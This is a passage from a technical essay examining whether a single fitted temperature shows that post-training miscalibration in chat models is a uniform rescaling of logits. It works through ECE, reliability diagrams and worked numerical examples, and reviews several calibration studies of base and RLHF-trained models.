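# Temperature scaling as a test of whether post-RLHF miscalibration is a global logit-scale shift

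## Calibration, temperature and the overconfidence of chat models

Temperature scaling corrects classifiers whose probabilities are too high or too low by dividing all their raw scores by one number, the temperature. Researchers have tried it on chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because these models tend to be overconfident. For example, they may give 90% probability to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Before they are trained in conversation, the same models are usually much less overconfident. In several studies, a single temperature removes most of the excess confidence. This could be because the later training multiplied every score by the same factor, which division would undo. It could also be because training raised confidence a lot in some places and hardly at all in others, and one temperature happens to work fairly well across them.

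### From scores to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. Write z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature; then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

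where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T = 1 gives the model as its developers trained it. A higher T flattens the probabilities and a lower T sharpens them.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.844 | 0.571 |
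| Sydney | 2 | 0.114 | 0.257 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.042 | 0.172 |

Raising the temperature above 1 preserves the ranking of the answers but shrinks the ratios between their probabilities. Canberra's logit is 2 higher than Sydney's, which makes Canberra e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely at T = 1. At T = 2.5 the difference is effectively 0.8, and Canberra is only 2.2 times as likely. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three wouldn't change any probability. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the logits aren't even needed, since raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing gives the same result.

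Many users know temperature as the setting that controls how varied generated text is. In calibration work, researchers instead fit it to data so that the model's confidence more closely matches its accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) expresses this as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top answer.

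No finite set of answers can check this at every p, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

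with n_m predictions in bin m and n in all. Take ten answers. On four of them the model's confidence is 0.6, and two of the four are right. On the other six the confidence is 0.9, and four are right. The 0.6 bin has a gap of 0.10 and the 0.9 bin a gap of |0.667 − 0.90| = 0.233, so

ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18.

ECE has weaknesses that matter for chat models. It ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can score the same. Opposite errors can also cancel inside a bin. If the 0.9 bin held equal numbers of history questions, all answered correctly, and law questions, answered with 80% accuracy, its gap would be zero even though the model was underconfident on history and overconfident on law. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas *Language Models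 (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

A language model's calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, because the answer is a single token and the probabilities of A, B, C and D can serve directly as confidences. Longer answers are harder because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 responses to each question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

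Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

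Temperature changes calibration but mostly has little effect on discrimination. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which uses yes/no questions about whether one variable directly causes another, raising the temperature applied to Gemma-31B's saved Yes and No logits lowered its ECE and hardly changed its AUROC. AUROC depends on how questions are ordered by confidence. With two options, temperature cannot change that order, because confidence depends only on the logit margin and all margins are divided by the same number. With three or more options, the order can change slightly, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Temperature scaling never changes the top answer to a question, so it cannot correct a wrong answer.

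### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling fits T on labelled examples that played no part in training. The model runs on them once, and its logits are saved. For each candidate T, these logits give a negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer), and the T with the smallest value is kept. The model's weights stay fixed. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the same procedure for a language model, with a prompt as the example and the correct next token as its label.

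Suppose we fit a temperature on held-out questions with two options each, where the model always assigns probability 0.9 to its choice but is right only 70% of the time. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a logit margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The average loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.7, which corresponds to a margin of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The fitted temperature is therefore 2.20 / 0.85, or about 2.6.

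Real questions have varying margins, so a computer has to search for T. The search is easy because, as Mattei and Loureiro prove, the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. (If it gets everything right, the fit drives T to zero, which is a good reason not to use a tiny held-out set.) They also show that, at the minimum, the average loss on the correct answers equals the average loss expected under the tempered model's own probabilities. This condition applies to an average over the whole held-out set and doesn't require calibration on each part of it.

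Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling standard practice for neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a set of binary predictions was calibrated. A fitted 1/T of 1 meant no detectable fault, and a value below 1 meant the probabilities varied too much.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce one network's ECE on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, from 16.53% to 1.26%. They also tried a more flexible correction with a separate multiplier for each category, and on their data the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. They concluded that the miscalibration was intrinsically low-dimensional, meaning that one number captured most of it. The idea that chat models are uniformly rescaled base models is similar. But Guo and colleagues fitted a new temperature for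 each dataset and network, and assumed that the held-out and test examples came from the same distribution. They had no need to test whether one temperature would work for both bird photographs and newspaper articles, whereas a chat model faces tasks at least that different.

### From base model to chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model only to predict text, and all training after that is post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the web page that introduced the model in March 2023, states that the base version was trained to predict the next word in public and licensed data, and that it needs careful prompting to answer a question at all.

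Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on examples of good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences as a score, then train the chat model to produce higher-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a scoring model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Developers also use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, rewarding a response if, for example, its final number in a mathematics problem is correct.

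The reason to expect a base model to be calibrated is its training loss. Next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, which is again the negative log-likelihood. Suppose a model gives 70% to its top answer on a batch of questions and is right on 60% of them. Counting only right and wrong, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest value any confidence can give. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Under a proper loss, a miscalibrated model could still reduce its loss by correcting its confidence.

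In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and renormalize. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has the same magnitude as the gap between how often such strings occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text. If the gap is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone could reduce its loss.

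Nobody has proved that real training finds all such adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the easy ones, an idea they take from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). The assumption is plausible but can fail. The image classifiers of 2017 were also trained on cross-entropy, yet they were overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can lower its training loss further just by becoming more confident about them.

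The evidence suggests that base language models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly in a familiar format, but less reliably so elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues found their larger models well calibrated on a wide range of lettered multiple-choice questions, though replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from several families. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but the same models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

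Reinforcement learning offers no such assurance, because the reward depends on which response the model produces, not on how well the model's probabilities match the facts. If a question has two candidate answers, with 60% and 40% chances of being right, a calibrated model that samples them at those rates is rewarded for a correct answer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the likelier answer is rewarded 60% of the time. Unless something else in the training counteracts it, this reward pushes the model towards certainty. DPO does not use a proper loss either.

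The evidence on SFT is mixed. SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss, so the theory extends to it, and one comparison supports this. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Yet *BaseCal* (2026), reviewing earlier work, lists overconfidence as a result of instruction tuning as well as RLHF. These findings need not conflict, because cross-entropy at best calibrates a model to the text in its training set, and a collection of model responses differs from a set of exam questions, including in its mix of easy and hard ones. The effect of reinforcement learning on checkable answers looks clearer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence rises during such training and that overconfidence on mathematics gets worse.

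### The GPT-4 chart

OpenAI's reliability diagrams for GPT-4 made the problem widely known. The two diagrams used a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's points lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI called the base model highly calibrated and acknowledged that post-training had reduced its calibration.

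Kalai and colleagues reprinted the chart in 2025, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites OpenAI's GPT-4 results for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The results are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they cover one model on part of one benchmark, with single-letter answers. The diagrams also count all four options on every question, not only the top one, so their ECE values are not directly comparable to those that Guo and colleagues reported for image classifiers.

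OpenAI also did not add a third diagram with a fitted temperature. Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that T = 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of one of their own RLHF-trained models, but GPT-4 may not have responded in the same way. Its ECE of 0.074 doesn't show whether training changed confidence uniformly, because that value could come from mild overconfidence on every question or from severe overconfidence on some subjects and none on others.

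## What a single fitted temperature can and cannot show

Suppose OpenAI had fitted a temperature to the post-trained GPT-4 and found that it brought the ECE back down from 0.074 to 0.007. That result alone wouldn't show that post-training had multiplied the base model's logits by one factor, because several quite different changes to a model can cause miscalibration that one temperature corrects.

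### Three hypotheses

Write z_base(x) for the base model's logits after some text x, and z_chat(x) for the chat model's logits after the same text. A strict scale shift means that there is a single positive number α such that

z_chat(x) = α · z_base(x) + c(x)

for every text x. Here c(x) is a number added to all the logits at once. It can differ from text to text, but the softmax ignores it. In terms of probabilities, the hypothesis is

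p_chat(token | x) ∝ p_base(token | x)^α

and an α above 1 makes the chat model more confident. With α = 2, base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Uniform overconfidence is a weaker claim about the chat model alone. It means that one temperature above 1 calibrates the model on every task and every kind of token, even if its answers and its ranking of the alternatives differ from the base model's. Calibration within every group, called multicalibration, is much more demanding than calibration on average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) treats ordinary calibration as the special case with a single group that contains everything.

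Redistribution of confidence means that the temperature the chat model needs varies between tasks, contexts or kinds of token, or that no single temperature calibrates it well enough even within one of them. As an example of the second case, a model answering two-option questions from one task might be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 65% of the time when its confidence is 0.6. The more confident answers need T ≈ 2.6 and the less confident ones need T ≈ 0.66, so any single temperature leaves at least one group miscalibrated.

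### From a scale shift to recovery, and back

If post-training was a strict scale shift, dividing the chat model's logits by α gives z_base(x) + c(x)/α, whose softmax is exactly the base model's distribution. So if the base model was calibrated, the chat model is calibrated at T = α.

Whether the usual fitting procedure would find α is a separate matter. Under a strict scale shift, the chat model at temperature T has the same probabilities as the base model at temperature T/α, and therefore the same loss. The fitted temperatures must then satisfy

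T_chat = α · T_base

where T_base is the temperature that best fits the base model on the same held-out examples. The fit returns α only if T_base = 1. That is guaranteed (with enough examples) when the base model's probabilities are calibrated for all the options together, but calibration of the top answer isn't quite enough. Suppose the base model always gives its three options 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they turn out to be correct 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Its top answer is perfectly calibrated, yet T_base is about 1.45, because the loss also penalizes the errors further down. With α = 2 the chat model's fitted temperature would be 2.9.

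Base models aren't calibrated everywhere. Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics. If α is 2 everywhere, but the base model fits best at T = 1 on trivia and T = 0.8 on worked mathematics, then by the same formula the chat model will need T = 2 on trivia and T = 1.6 on mathematics, even though post-training scaled the logits by the same factor on both. Variation in the chat model's temperature therefore doesn't refute a strict scale shift unless the ratio T_chat / T_base also varies, and checking that requires fitting a temperature to both models.

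A single temperature can restore calibration even if post-training did not simply rescale the logits. Suppose a base model answers 100 two-option questions with confidence 0.6 on each and gets 60 right. Post-training teaches it some facts, which corrects 20 of its wrong answers, so it now gets 80 right, with confidence 0.94 on every question. That confidence corresponds to a logit margin of ln 16. Setting T = 2 halves the margin to ln 4, which gives a confidence of exactly 0.8 and calibrates the chat model perfectly. But multiplying the base model's logits by a positive α could not have reversed the order of the options on the 20 changed questions. On the other 80, the margin grew from ln 1.5 to ln 16, a factor of 6.8 rather than the 2 that the fitted temperature would suggest. The temperature measured only how far the chat model's confidence exceeded its own accuracy, which had also risen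 during post-training.

Changed answers can also bias a method that fits the temperature without labels. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the chat model's distribution closest to the base model's. If the strict hypothesis were true, the two would match exactly at T = α. But the models sometimes prefer different answers. When they disagree on a two-option question, the base model gives less than half its probability to the chat model's choice, so the tempered chat model gets closest to it at 50–50, which requires an infinite temperature. Enough such questions push the shared temperature too high and leave the chat model underconfident.

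Luo and colleagues state that, for any number of options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This isn't always true with three or more options. If the chat model's logits are 3, 2.9 and −5 and the base model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the best temperature is about 5.4. Still, disagreement between the models matters enough in practice that Luo and colleagues drop the questions where they disagree from the fit. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps these questions at reduced weights and gets a lower average ECE in nearly all the configurations it tests. A strict scale shift would produce no such disagreements.

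A temperature can also improve calibration by erasing nearly all the differences in confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fits a temperature to the log-odds of the numerical confidence stated by a model trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 47.9. It compressed stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of about 0.50 to 0.62. It would be odd to say this recovered good probabilities that training had stretched. These are stated confidences and not logits, so the result isn't direct evidence about α, but a very high temperature fitted to logits would deserve the same suspicion.

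### The pooling example

Averaging can completely hide the difference between uniform overconfidence and redistribution. For example, the chat model might answer two equally large groups of two-option questions with confidence 0.90 on every question, but be right 80% of the time in group A and 70% in group B.

Accuracy across both groups is 75%. A temperature of 2 reduces the logit margin from ln 9 to ln 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.75, so pooled ECE falls from 0.15 to zero. But group A is now underconfident by 5 percentage points and group B is overconfident by 5. Calibrating each group separately requires T = ln 9 / ln 4 ≈ 1.58 for A and T = ln 9 / ln(7/3) ≈ 2.59 for B.

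| Temperature | Confidence in A (80% right) | Confidence in B (70% right) | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fitted (T = 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Fitted on both together (T = 2) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fitted on A, used on both (T ≈ 1.58) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Fitted on each separately | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |

The problem also has little effect on the loss used for fitting. T = 2 achieves 93% of the reduction in average loss, relative to no correction, that two separate temperatures would. With only 100 questions per group, the standard error of each group's accuracy would be 4 or 5 points, about the size of the errors that T = 2 leaves behind, so a researcher could split the results by group and still miss those errors.

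Good pooled calibration after fitting one temperature is weak evidence against redistribution. Uniform overconfidence would produce it, but moderate redistribution can too. Poor calibration would be more informative, because if the base model is calibrated on some set of questions and no temperature calibrates the chat model on the same set, that rules out a strict scale shift for those questions.

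Statisticians call the hidden error grouping loss. The average squared error of a set of confidences is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss, and an irreducible part that comes from chance. In the example, the total at T = 1 is 0.21, made up of 0.0225 for calibration, 0.0025 for grouping and 0.185 for chance. Dividing the logits by T = 2 removes the calibration loss but doesn't change the other two parts. With two options it can't change them, because questions that had equal confidence before the division still have equal confidence after it. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against the belief that a calibrated classifier outputs the true probability for each case. The forecaster who says 30% every morning is a counterexample to that belief.

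Real language models show the same effect. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall reliability diagram lay close to the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. This shows that a near-perfect overall diagram can hide large errors in easily identified groups, but it doesn't test the scale hypothesis, because the confidence scores came from answer consistency rather than tempered logits.

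### One temperature per dataset, or one for all

The last row of the table shows why many apparently successful tests reveal little about uniformity. If researchers fit a new temperature on each dataset and report only the ECE afterwards, A and B both appear perfectly calibrated, just as they would if both had needed T = 2. The evidence of redistribution is in the fitted temperatures, which papers often don't report. Accuracy doesn't help, because changing the temperature doesn't affect it. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (2023) uses this property to fit a separate temperature for each demographic group without changing any of the classifier's predictions.

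Luo and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. That is sensible if the aim is good calibration on each subject, but the ECEs could be low even if the 57 temperatures were very different. Kadavath and colleagues used a single temperature, T = 2.5, for all their evaluations, and it could have failed to give good calibration on some of them.

A shared temperature is informative only if calibration error is measured separately for each task. In the second row of the table, A and B share one temperature, and calibration still looks perfect because the row reports only the pooled ECE. A stricter test is to fit the temperature on one task and apply it to another. A temperature fitted on A leaves a gap of 10 points on B, twice the gap that the pooled fit leaves in either group. If the base model isn't calibrated on both tasks, the test should compare the ratio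 T_chat / T_base across tasks instead.

### What a strict scale shift predicts

All these tests look only at how often the chat model is right. A strict scale shift also makes predictions that need no correct answers, just the base model and the chat model run on identical text:

- **The same greedy answers.** If both models always output their most likely token, they pick the same first token, which leaves them with the same text, and so on to the end. Their whole responses are identical, and so is their accuracy.
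- **The same ranks.** The order of the tokens is the same all the way down the vocabulary.
- **Log-odds on a line through the origin.** For any two tokens i and j, ln(p_i / p_j) in the chat model is α times its value in the base model. If the base model finds Canberra e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as Sydney and α = 2.5, the chat model finds it e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely. Every pair of tokens in every context should fall on the same line.
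- **One temperature for all tasks and token types.** This holds for T_chat itself where the base model is calibrated, and for T_chat / T_base in general.
- **The same discrimination.** At T = α the chat model's confidences are the base model's, so the AUROC must match. On two-option questions it must match at any temperature.

The first prediction is strictly false for any functioning chat model, because post-training is meant to change what the model writes. A scale shift might still hold approximately, or in limited settings such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Comparing token ranks directly can help show whether it does.

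Tests of the predictions also detect different failures. Suppose post-training multiplied the logits by 1.5 after some texts and by 4 after others. Greedy answers and ranks would still match the base model's everywhere, so comparing ranks would miss the difference in scale. But the log-odds would lie on two lines instead of one, and the fitted temperatures would differ. Conversely, a shared slope among a few top tokens wouldn't rule out rank changes further down.

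The text given to the two models must be identical, or the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Chat models normally receive a question inside special formatting that marks who is speaking, whereas researchers often give a base model a few worked examples and no such formatting. A fitted temperature also doesn't identify which stage of training raised the confidence. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) originally blamed RLHF for the repetitive behaviour of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. The observations still stand, but the post's author later corrected the explanation after receiving evidence from multiple credible sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model.

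A strict scale shift raises the probability of each next token to the power α and renormalizes at every step. For answers longer than one token, this differs from raising the probability of each whole answer to that power. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, and starts with B 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The most likely complete answer starts with B, at 40%, against 6% for each of the others. With α = 2, sharpening token by token raises the share of answers starting with A from 60% to 69%, while sharpening whole answers raises the share starting with B from 40% to 82%.

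Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which raising the temperature at each step makes the complete output less varied. If post-training multiplied the logits by α at every step, dividing them by α at every step restores the base model's distribution over complete answers. But a temperature fitted afterwards to the probabilities of complete answers, or of groups of answers with the same meaning, need not equal α.

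### What temperature preserves

Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of tokens within any one context, but when questions have more than two options, it can change how the questions rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give a three-option example in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*.

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
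| Question 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Question 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Question 2 has two strong candidates and one weak one. At T = 1, the close runner-up keeps its confidence below question 1's. At T = 3, the two moderately weak options in question 1 together take more probability, so question 2 has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) constructs a similar case with four options.

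Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two confidences can cross only at isolated temperatures. But a pair that crosses at T = 1.5 stays swapped at T = 2 unless it crosses again, so isolated crossings don't show that swaps are rare. Their experiments are better support. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE of three image classifiers, and confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, one temperature per model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the confidence order at all, so sending the least confident items to a human would catch exactly the same errors as before.

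Temperature scaling is a special case of matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues also considered. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a vector, so each new logit can depend on all the old ones. In temperature scaling, W multiplies every logit by the same number and b is zero. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full W would have ten billion entries, and *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) rejects matrix scaling for language models as computationally infeasible.

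Mattei and Loureiro proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, first released in February 2026, that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear kind that never changes the top answer. The proof uses tied logits. If all the logits are zero, every option is tied for first place, and the correction must preserve that tie, so all the entries of b must be equal. Other ties, such as logits of 1 for two or three options and 0 for the rest, force the off-diagonal entries in each column of W to be equal. They also force each diagonal entry to exceed the others in its column by the same amount β. The corrected logits are then βz plus a number common to all the options, which doesn't affect the softmax output. The proof also shows that β must be positive, so the correction is temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

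Even if post-training left the top answers unchanged, this theorem supports inferring a scale shift from recovery only if post-training acted as one fixed linear map on the logits. There is no particular reason to expect that. A multiplier that varies with the text preserves every top answer without being a fixed linear map. The theorem also assumes that the map preserves the top answer for every possible logit vector. A language model computes its logits from an internal vector with far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so most logit vectors never occur, and other linear maps might preserve the top answer on all those that do.

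### Answer letters and the rest of the vocabulary

Most calibration tests on multiple-choice questions keep only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to add up to 1. This hides any change in how the model splits probability between the letters and all other tokens.

| | Base model | Strict scale shift, α = 2 | Actual chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.16 |
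| "The" | 0.94 | 0.998 | 0.20 |
| A's share of the two letters | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The base model tends to begin a sentence, while the chat model has learned to reply with a letter. Among the letters alone, post-training squared the odds of A against B, so T = 2 exactly recovers the base model's probability of 0.67. Over the whole vocabulary, a strict scale shift would have made the letters even less likely, but their total probability rose from 6% to 80%. Tests restricted to the letters can't distinguish the last two columns.

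The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities makes a large difference to ECE. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE both ways for five small chat models on five datasets, with five prompt variants each. The two values differed by 0.149 on average, twice the ECE that OpenAI reported for the post-trained GPT-4. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct classified the sentiment of film reviews under a prompt variant that changed the output format, and ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after rescaling. The differences were largest under this variant and one that included worked examples, where probability often spreads to words of reasoning or to letters from the examples.

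Rescaling is defensible if the goal is to measure how sure a model is of its answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the total probability on the answer labels mostly reflected whether a model had grasped the task format, and that a Mistral base model looked far better calibrated once the other tokens were excluded. But the claim that training multiplied all logits by one factor also covers those other tokens, and answering in the requested format is one of the main things post-training teaches.

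The letters may not represent the chat model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most likely letter at the first token with the answer the model then wrote. For Llama2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the two differed 51.4% of the time, and accuracy was 34.9% by first-token letter and 41.0% by written answer. A temperature fitted to these letters could make their probabilities well calibrated, but about half the time those probabilities would be for an answer the model didn't give.

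## Studies in which one temperature restores calibration

Several research groups have fitted a temperature to chat models and found that it removes most of the calibration error. Their studies differ in how many tasks share one temperature and whether they include the base model for comparison, so they don't all test the same hypothesis.

### One temperature for three evaluations

Kadavath and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in July 2022 and called it a quick experiment. They used RLHF to turn their base models into a helpful and harmless assistant, then plotted its calibration on three evaluations. Calibration looked very poor on all three, but dividing the logits by the same temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed it in each case.

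A single temperature that calibrates all three evaluations is stronger evidence of uniformity than a separate fit for each task, because at least one curve would stay visibly wrong unless all three needed similar temperatures. How similar they must be depends on how confident the model was. For example, if the model gives 0.99 to its answer on every two-option question, T = 2.5 lowers that to 0.86.

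| Temperature the task really needs | Accuracy on the task | Error left by T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 9 points underconfident |
| 2 | 0.91 | 5 points underconfident |
| 3 | 0.82 | 4 points overconfident |
| 4 | 0.76 | 10 points overconfident |

Errors of 9 or 10 points would be obvious on a calibration curve, but errors of 4 or 5 could still be described as "largely fixed". So the result suggests that the three evaluations needed temperatures between about 2 and 3, but it can't show that they needed the same one. Kadavath and colleagues published curves for this experiment but no ECE values, which would narrow the range. Still, their larger base models were well calibrated on this kind of question, so 2.5 is a reasonable first estimate of α.

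They weren't surprised by the overconfidence, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature can fix. For example, if training made a model equally certain of its right and wrong answers, a temperature could lower its confidence to match its average accuracy, but that confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

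Kadavath and colleagues note a similar result in the paper that introduced their training recipe, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). On a test of gender bias, the RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. This test compares the RLHF models directly with a base model and needs no correct answers. A strict scale shift with α = 2.5 predicts a match at a base temperature of 1/2.5 = 0.4. Kadavath and colleagues don't give the temperature of the match, and α could differ anyway because their base models were trained on 850 billion tokens and the earlier ones on 400 billion. A bias score also summarizes many items in one number, so two models can get the same score while disagreeing on many of the items.

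### Predicting how people answer surveys

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) applies temperature scaling to a task with no right answers, in which models predict how a demographic group answers a survey question. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether belief in God is important for being a good person, 54.8% said it was and 45.2% said it wasn't. A perfect prediction gives the two answer letters those probabilities. A model that puts 99% on the first letter correctly identifies the majority view but assigns it far too much probability.

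The questions covered American political and social attitudes, attitudes in different countries, and interest in particular books. The researchers used two steering methods. In both they told the models which group to imitate, and in one they also showed them that group's answers to five similar questions. For each combination of dataset and steering method, they fitted a separate temperature that minimized total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares). They used the same survey results for fitting and evaluation, so these aren't held-out errors.

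| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Total variation before | Total variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

I don't think the table shows that temperature scaling can't help Llama, although it looks that way, so I wouldn't use it as evidence of redistribution.

 

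A very high temperature makes all options equally likely, which gives a total variation of only 0.363 on these questions. A thorough search should therefore have brought Llama well below 0.469. On the questions about different countries, the fitted temperature raised Llama's total variation from 0.455 to 0.491, which a correct fit can't do because it could have kept T = 1. Something probably went wrong in the search or in reading off the answer probabilities.

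GPT-4's ECE after scaling is low, but on average 27% of its probability is still on the wrong options. When Meister and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the percentages instead, total variation was 0.229, so its letter probabilities differed from the distribution it could report by more than a change of scale. The study also used separate temperatures, so it did not test uniformity.

### Using the base model in place of labels

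Luo and colleagues call their 2025 method Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It fits a temperature without correct answers, in five steps:

1. Run the chat model and a base model on the same multiple-choice questions and save the logits of the answer letters.
2. Convert the base model's logits into probabilities, which serve as targets.
3. Discard every question on which the two models prefer different letters.
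4. On the remaining questions, find the T that minimizes the average of Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i(T)), where p_i is the base model's probability for option i and q_i(T) is the chat model's probability at temperature T.
5. Use that T for all the chat model's answers, including those on which the models disagree.

The quantity in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the chat model gives 0.95 to an answer on a two-option question and the base model gives it 0.75. Their logit margins are ln 19 and ln 3, and T ≈ 2.7 makes them match. On a second question, where the chat model again gives 0.95 but the base model gives 0.85, the matching temperature is T ≈ 1.7. If the set contains both questions, the fitted temperature falls between these values and some divergence remains. A strict scale shift would leave none, so the remaining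 divergence would test the hypothesis more directly than ECE, the main measure Luo and colleagues use to judge their method.

For MMLU, a separate temperature was fitted for each of the 57 subjects, and the reported ECE is the average across them. The last column shows ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the correct answers to fit the temperature.

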